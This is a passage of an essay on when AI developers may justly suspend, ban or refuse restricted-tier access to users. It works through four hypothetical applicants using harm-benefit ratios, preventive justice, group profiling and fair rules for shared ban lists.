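If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. Suppose a rule catches half of all misuses and 1 per cent of legitimate uses, and blocks both completely. The third ratio is then 50 and the fourth is 1. Suppose also that an average misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as an average use does good. If a restricted tier has one misuse for every 1,000 uses, and an ordinary chatbot one for every 10 million, the results are:

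- restricted tier: 1/1,000 × 10,000 × 50 × 1 = 500
- ordinary chatbot: 1/10,000,000 × 10,000 × 50 × 1 = 0.05

The harm the rule prevents is 500 times the value it destroys in the restricted tier, but only one-twentieth of the value it destroys on the ordinary chatbot. A developer can therefore be right to refuse someone access to a restricted tier on evidence that wouldn't justify closing an ordinary account.

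### Acting before anyone has done harm

The technician hasn't hurt anyone. *Preventive Justice* (Ashworth and Zedner, 2014) examines the measures states use against people in his position, from stop-and-search to preventive detention. The University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* describes such measures as taken against people "before they have done any harm, lest they should do harm".

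Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but they say it also has a duty of justice to respect each individual's rights. They worry that protection usually takes priority, as Carvalho (2015) explains in *Review of Preventive justice*. Their book discusses a presumption of harmlessness, which would treat people as harmless until there is good evidence that they aren't. A developer that bans the technician for one sentence barely applies such a presumption, since he might have been venting or might have changed his mind by morning.

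The developer can reply that Ashworth and Zedner are writing about coercion by the state, whereas a company that closes an account doesn't imprison anyone. The technician has also done more than think, because he chose to announce a plan. Carvalho criticizes the book more generally for borrowing its principles from punishment and paying too little attention to why prevention seems legitimate in a liberal society. Prevention sometimes seems legitimate because it protects liberty, and the people the technician might infect also have a claim to live freely.

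The strength of this reply depends on what the person loses. UKRI's description of the *Preventive Justice* research project says that civil preventive measures need justification and principled limits to the extent that they burden people in ways similar to punishment. Refusing someone a place in a restricted tier is hardly a punishment, but a permanent ban by every major developer could feel much like one to a programmer who works with a model all day.

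### Judging people by their group

An employer rejects a job applicant without meeting him because he ticked a box saying that he smokes, and studies suggest that smokers are less productive as a group. The paper *You are not worth the risk* argues that this kind of screening fails to respect applicants as unique, autonomous people, although how wrong it is depends on the context. A developer that banned the accountant because of her group would be doing something similar.

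Philosophers disagree about what is wrong here. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, holds that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics. By this standard, a developer may consider the accountant's membership but may not ignore her two years of harmless conversations. Benjamin Eidelson objects that this is only a general rule about being careful with evidence. He thinks the wrong is failing to respect people's autonomy, which here would mean forgetting that the accountant decides for herself what to do.

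In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger considers the harm of being mistaken. She describes an event where only 25 of the 500 people in the stands paid. Any one of them, say Alfred, is 95 per cent likely to have sneaked in, yet it seems wrong to fine him on that evidence alone. The accountant has a much stronger complaint than Alfred, because nobody has shown that even 1 per cent of people in groups like hers are dangerous.

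Bolinger also distinguishes thinking something likely from treating it as settled. Someone who treats a question as settled stops looking for evidence, so any mistake is harder to correct. Mistakes are also worse when the same people suffer them repeatedly. If many companies used the same visible trait, such as race, as a shortcut, people with that trait would lose opportunities at all of them.

A person's own choices can weaken the complaint. In another of Bolinger's examples, a guest goes to a Halloween party dressed as a member of staff, and a woman hands him her coat ticket. He can't complain much, because he chose to wear something with a well-known meaning. The accountant chose to join her group, but joining it means she thinks people should stop having children, not that she wants to kill them. Someone who knowingly joined a group planning murders would have far less to complain about.

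Defenders of group evidence point out that nobody can do without it. *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking. A developer also generalises when it trusts a security tester because they are certified. Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, argues that failing to see people as individuals doesn't adequately explain what makes stereotyping wrongful. These are good replies to anyone who wants developers to ignore groups altogether, but they don't justify closing the accountant's account on weak evidence.

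The engineer's case is different because her firm can act. Munch and Knudsen distinguish groups that have something like intentions, such as organisations, from social categories such as race or sex, which do nothing by themselves. When she uses her employer's account, the firm is the customer, and the developer can reasonably ask who controls it. When she opens a private account at home, the developer should treat her as a private person.

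An ownership rule might still discriminate. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination*, defines discrimination as treating people worse because they belong, or seem to belong, to a socially important group. An employer who hires for physical strength doesn't directly discriminate against women, even if he hires few of them. But he may do so indirectly, depending on why the job requires strength. Similarly, a rule aimed at firms that a foreign government could compel may mostly affect Chinese employees without targeting their ethnicity. But the rule would be discriminatory if the developer used ownership as a convenient way to avoid Chinese people.

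### Research, dissent and the power of a few firms

Anderljung and Hazell warn that if academics lose access to leading models, society will be less able to scrutinise them. A rule against dark opinions could similarly reduce scrutiny of other subjects. The philosopher might avoid testing his argument on a chatbot, and a novelist or a historian of terrorism might avoid chatbots too. This is a prediction, and nobody has measured the loss.

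The company can answer that it will leave ordinary accounts alone and give vetted researchers access to the dangerous capabilities. This deals with most of the problem, but it lets the company decide which of its critics get access. A researcher who has just published an embarrassing flaw would need the company's permission to look for the next one. An outside body could decide on researchers' applications instead, though it would need access to the company's security information.

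People who worry about private power also object to the combined effect of such denials. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that acts of private discrimination often matter little individually but together can have as much effect as a discriminatory law. Only a few firms build the best general-purpose models, so someone could lose access to all of them over the same opinion, even if the firms never coordinated.

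Firms can reply that they shouldn't have to serve everyone, and that a person they refuse can use an open-weight model. That is a reasonable answer if the person wants help writing emails, but less so if their work needs the best models. Giving the decision to the government has its own risks. After the order of June 2026, Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, complained that investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when President Trump did it. A power to exclude people needs limits whoever holds it, because political leaders change.

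### What to do about the four applicants

The table gives a judgement on each applicant. The legal column roughly summarises American and British law for cases where the company itself makes the decision.

| Applicant | Ordinary account | Restricted tier | Deciding fact | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Suspend; ban if a review finds he was serious | Refuse | He says he will do it himself | The company may refuse him |
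| Accountant | Allow | Judge her work, not her group | Her group doesn't want anyone killed | British law may protect her belief; American law mostly doesn't |
| Philosopher | Allow | Judge his work, with closer supervision for pathogen research | He defends an opinion but announces no plan | Protection is uncertain in Britain and patchy in America |
| Engineer | Allow her private account; the case against her firm is weak | Refuse the firm if its owners could obtain the capabilities | Who controls the firm | The company can probably refuse the firm, though a Californian law is untested |

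The technician is the easiest to refuse, but a developer could still overreact. Zedner, in *Terrorism, the ticking bomb, and criminal justice values*, warns that the scale and supposed imminence of an attack can make people consider measures they would normally find indefensible. A developer frightened of a pandemic might search the accounts of everyone the technician knows. But the size of the feared disaster doesn't justify acting against a person without evidence about that person.

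Suspending his account gives a reviewer time to check whether the announcement was a joke or part of a story. If it looks serious, the developer should ban him and tell the police. If it was probably a joke, the developer should restore his ordinary account but could still refuse him access to a restricted biology tier until it is sure he was joking.

The accountant would probably not get into a restricted tier, because accountants rarely need to write exploits or modify viruses. The refusal would be fair, since any other accountant would also be refused. If she did have a good reason to apply, asking about her membership might be justified.

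The philosopher's case is harder if he is also a virologist. He has said that extinction would be good, and he is asking for tools that could help bring it about. Applying the earlier decision rule strictly might mean refusing him, which would penalise him for his honesty. Closer supervision is better. For example, the developer could require a second scientist to approve his requests, which would also protect against a dangerous colleague who had kept quiet. But if he said that somebody ought to carry out the killing, he would be endorsing murder, and the developer could refuse him access to the tier.

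In the engineer's case, much depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic's worry about compulsion is persuasive for a model that can break into a power grid, but much less so for one no more dangerous than a model her firm's owners can download. The developer may have commercial reasons to refuse the firm anyway, but it shouldn't present them as safety reasons.

### Rules that both sides could accept

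People who favour denial and people who distrust it both have reason to avoid banning harmless people, since doing so prevents no attack. They could therefore agree on some rules even if they never agree about the philosopher.

| Rule | What the developer does | Why a supporter of denial can accept it | Where it conflicts with secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the person about the denial | Most people will notice anyway | It could warn a suspect whom the police are watching |
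| Reasons | Names the rule and the statement or conduct | An honest user can clear up a misunderstanding | It may show what the detector picks up |
| Appeal | Has someone new review the case, with power to reverse it | The company learns how often it is wrong | The user can't answer evidence he hasn't seen |
| Proportion | Blocks the dangerous capability before closing the account | It can still watch what the user does | A partial block shows which requests worry it |
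| Expiry | Reviews the denial after a set time | Old evidence says less about present danger | A known date lets an attacker wait |

Bolinger's work suggests another reason for quick appeals. In her view, people may act on a likely assumption if they will discover any mistake before they wrong someone. In her example, a guest walks towards a man who is probably a waiter, knowing that he can read the man's name badge before ordering a drink. A short suspension is somewhat like that walk, although it does burden the user. The longer the developer takes to review the evidence, the weaker this defence becomes.

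The requirement to give reasons is the hardest rule to apply because detection can depend on secrecy. Anderljung and Hazell observe that speed cameras work less well when drivers know where they are, and that tax authorities rarely explain how they detect fraud. But a driver who gets a fine still learns when and where he was speeding. A developer can tell the technician that it suspended him for a message on 3 May announcing an attack, without explaining how its software found the message.

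This won't always work. Someone could open several accounts, type a slightly different threat into each, and learn from the replies which wording escapes detection. In such cases the developer could give the user only the general rule and show the full evidence to an independent reviewer. The user would have to trust that reviewer, so this should be an exception. If the police ask the developer to delay telling a suspect, the delay should have an end date.

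How long a ban lasts should depend on the reason for it. If a firm is excluded because of who owns it, the exclusion should end when its ownership changes. A review after two years might restore an ordinary account to someone who made a single angry threat at 19, but he would still have to qualify for a restricted tier. For someone who had started buying laboratory equipment for an attack, the review might well extend the ban.

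### Sharing ban lists fairly

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. The article doesn't describe a shared list of people who have threatened violence.

Such a list would make a ban more effective, but it would also spread mistakes. Suppose everyone uses models from five developers, and each developer wrongly bans 1 in 100,000 harmless users. If their mistakes are independent, a harmless user's chance of losing all five accounts is 1 in 10²⁵. If the developers automatically copy each other's bans, one mistake is enough to lose all five, and this happens to about 1 harmless user in 20,000. Among a billion harmless users, that would be 50,000 people.

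A fair list would therefore have stricter rules than a single company's ban. A company should add someone only after a human review, for a serious plan or for conduct such as asking for help with an attack, and should record what the person did rather than what he believes. For the reason given earlier, other companies should review his account instead of closing it automatically. They could reasonably be quicker to refuse him access to a restricted tier, because a mistaken refusal there would harm him less.

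The person should also be able to find out that he is on the list, unless telling him would endanger an investigation. A successful appeal to one company should remove the entry everywhere. Otherwise he could win his appeal at OpenAI and still face suspicion at Anthropic years later. Entries should expire unless the company that made them reviews them again and renews them.

Under these rules, the technician could go on the list once a reviewer had concluded that he was serious. The accountant and the philosopher could not, even if a company disliked their views enough to refuse them as its own customers. The engineer shouldn't be on it either, because the only problem is her firm's owners, whom other developers can check for themselves.
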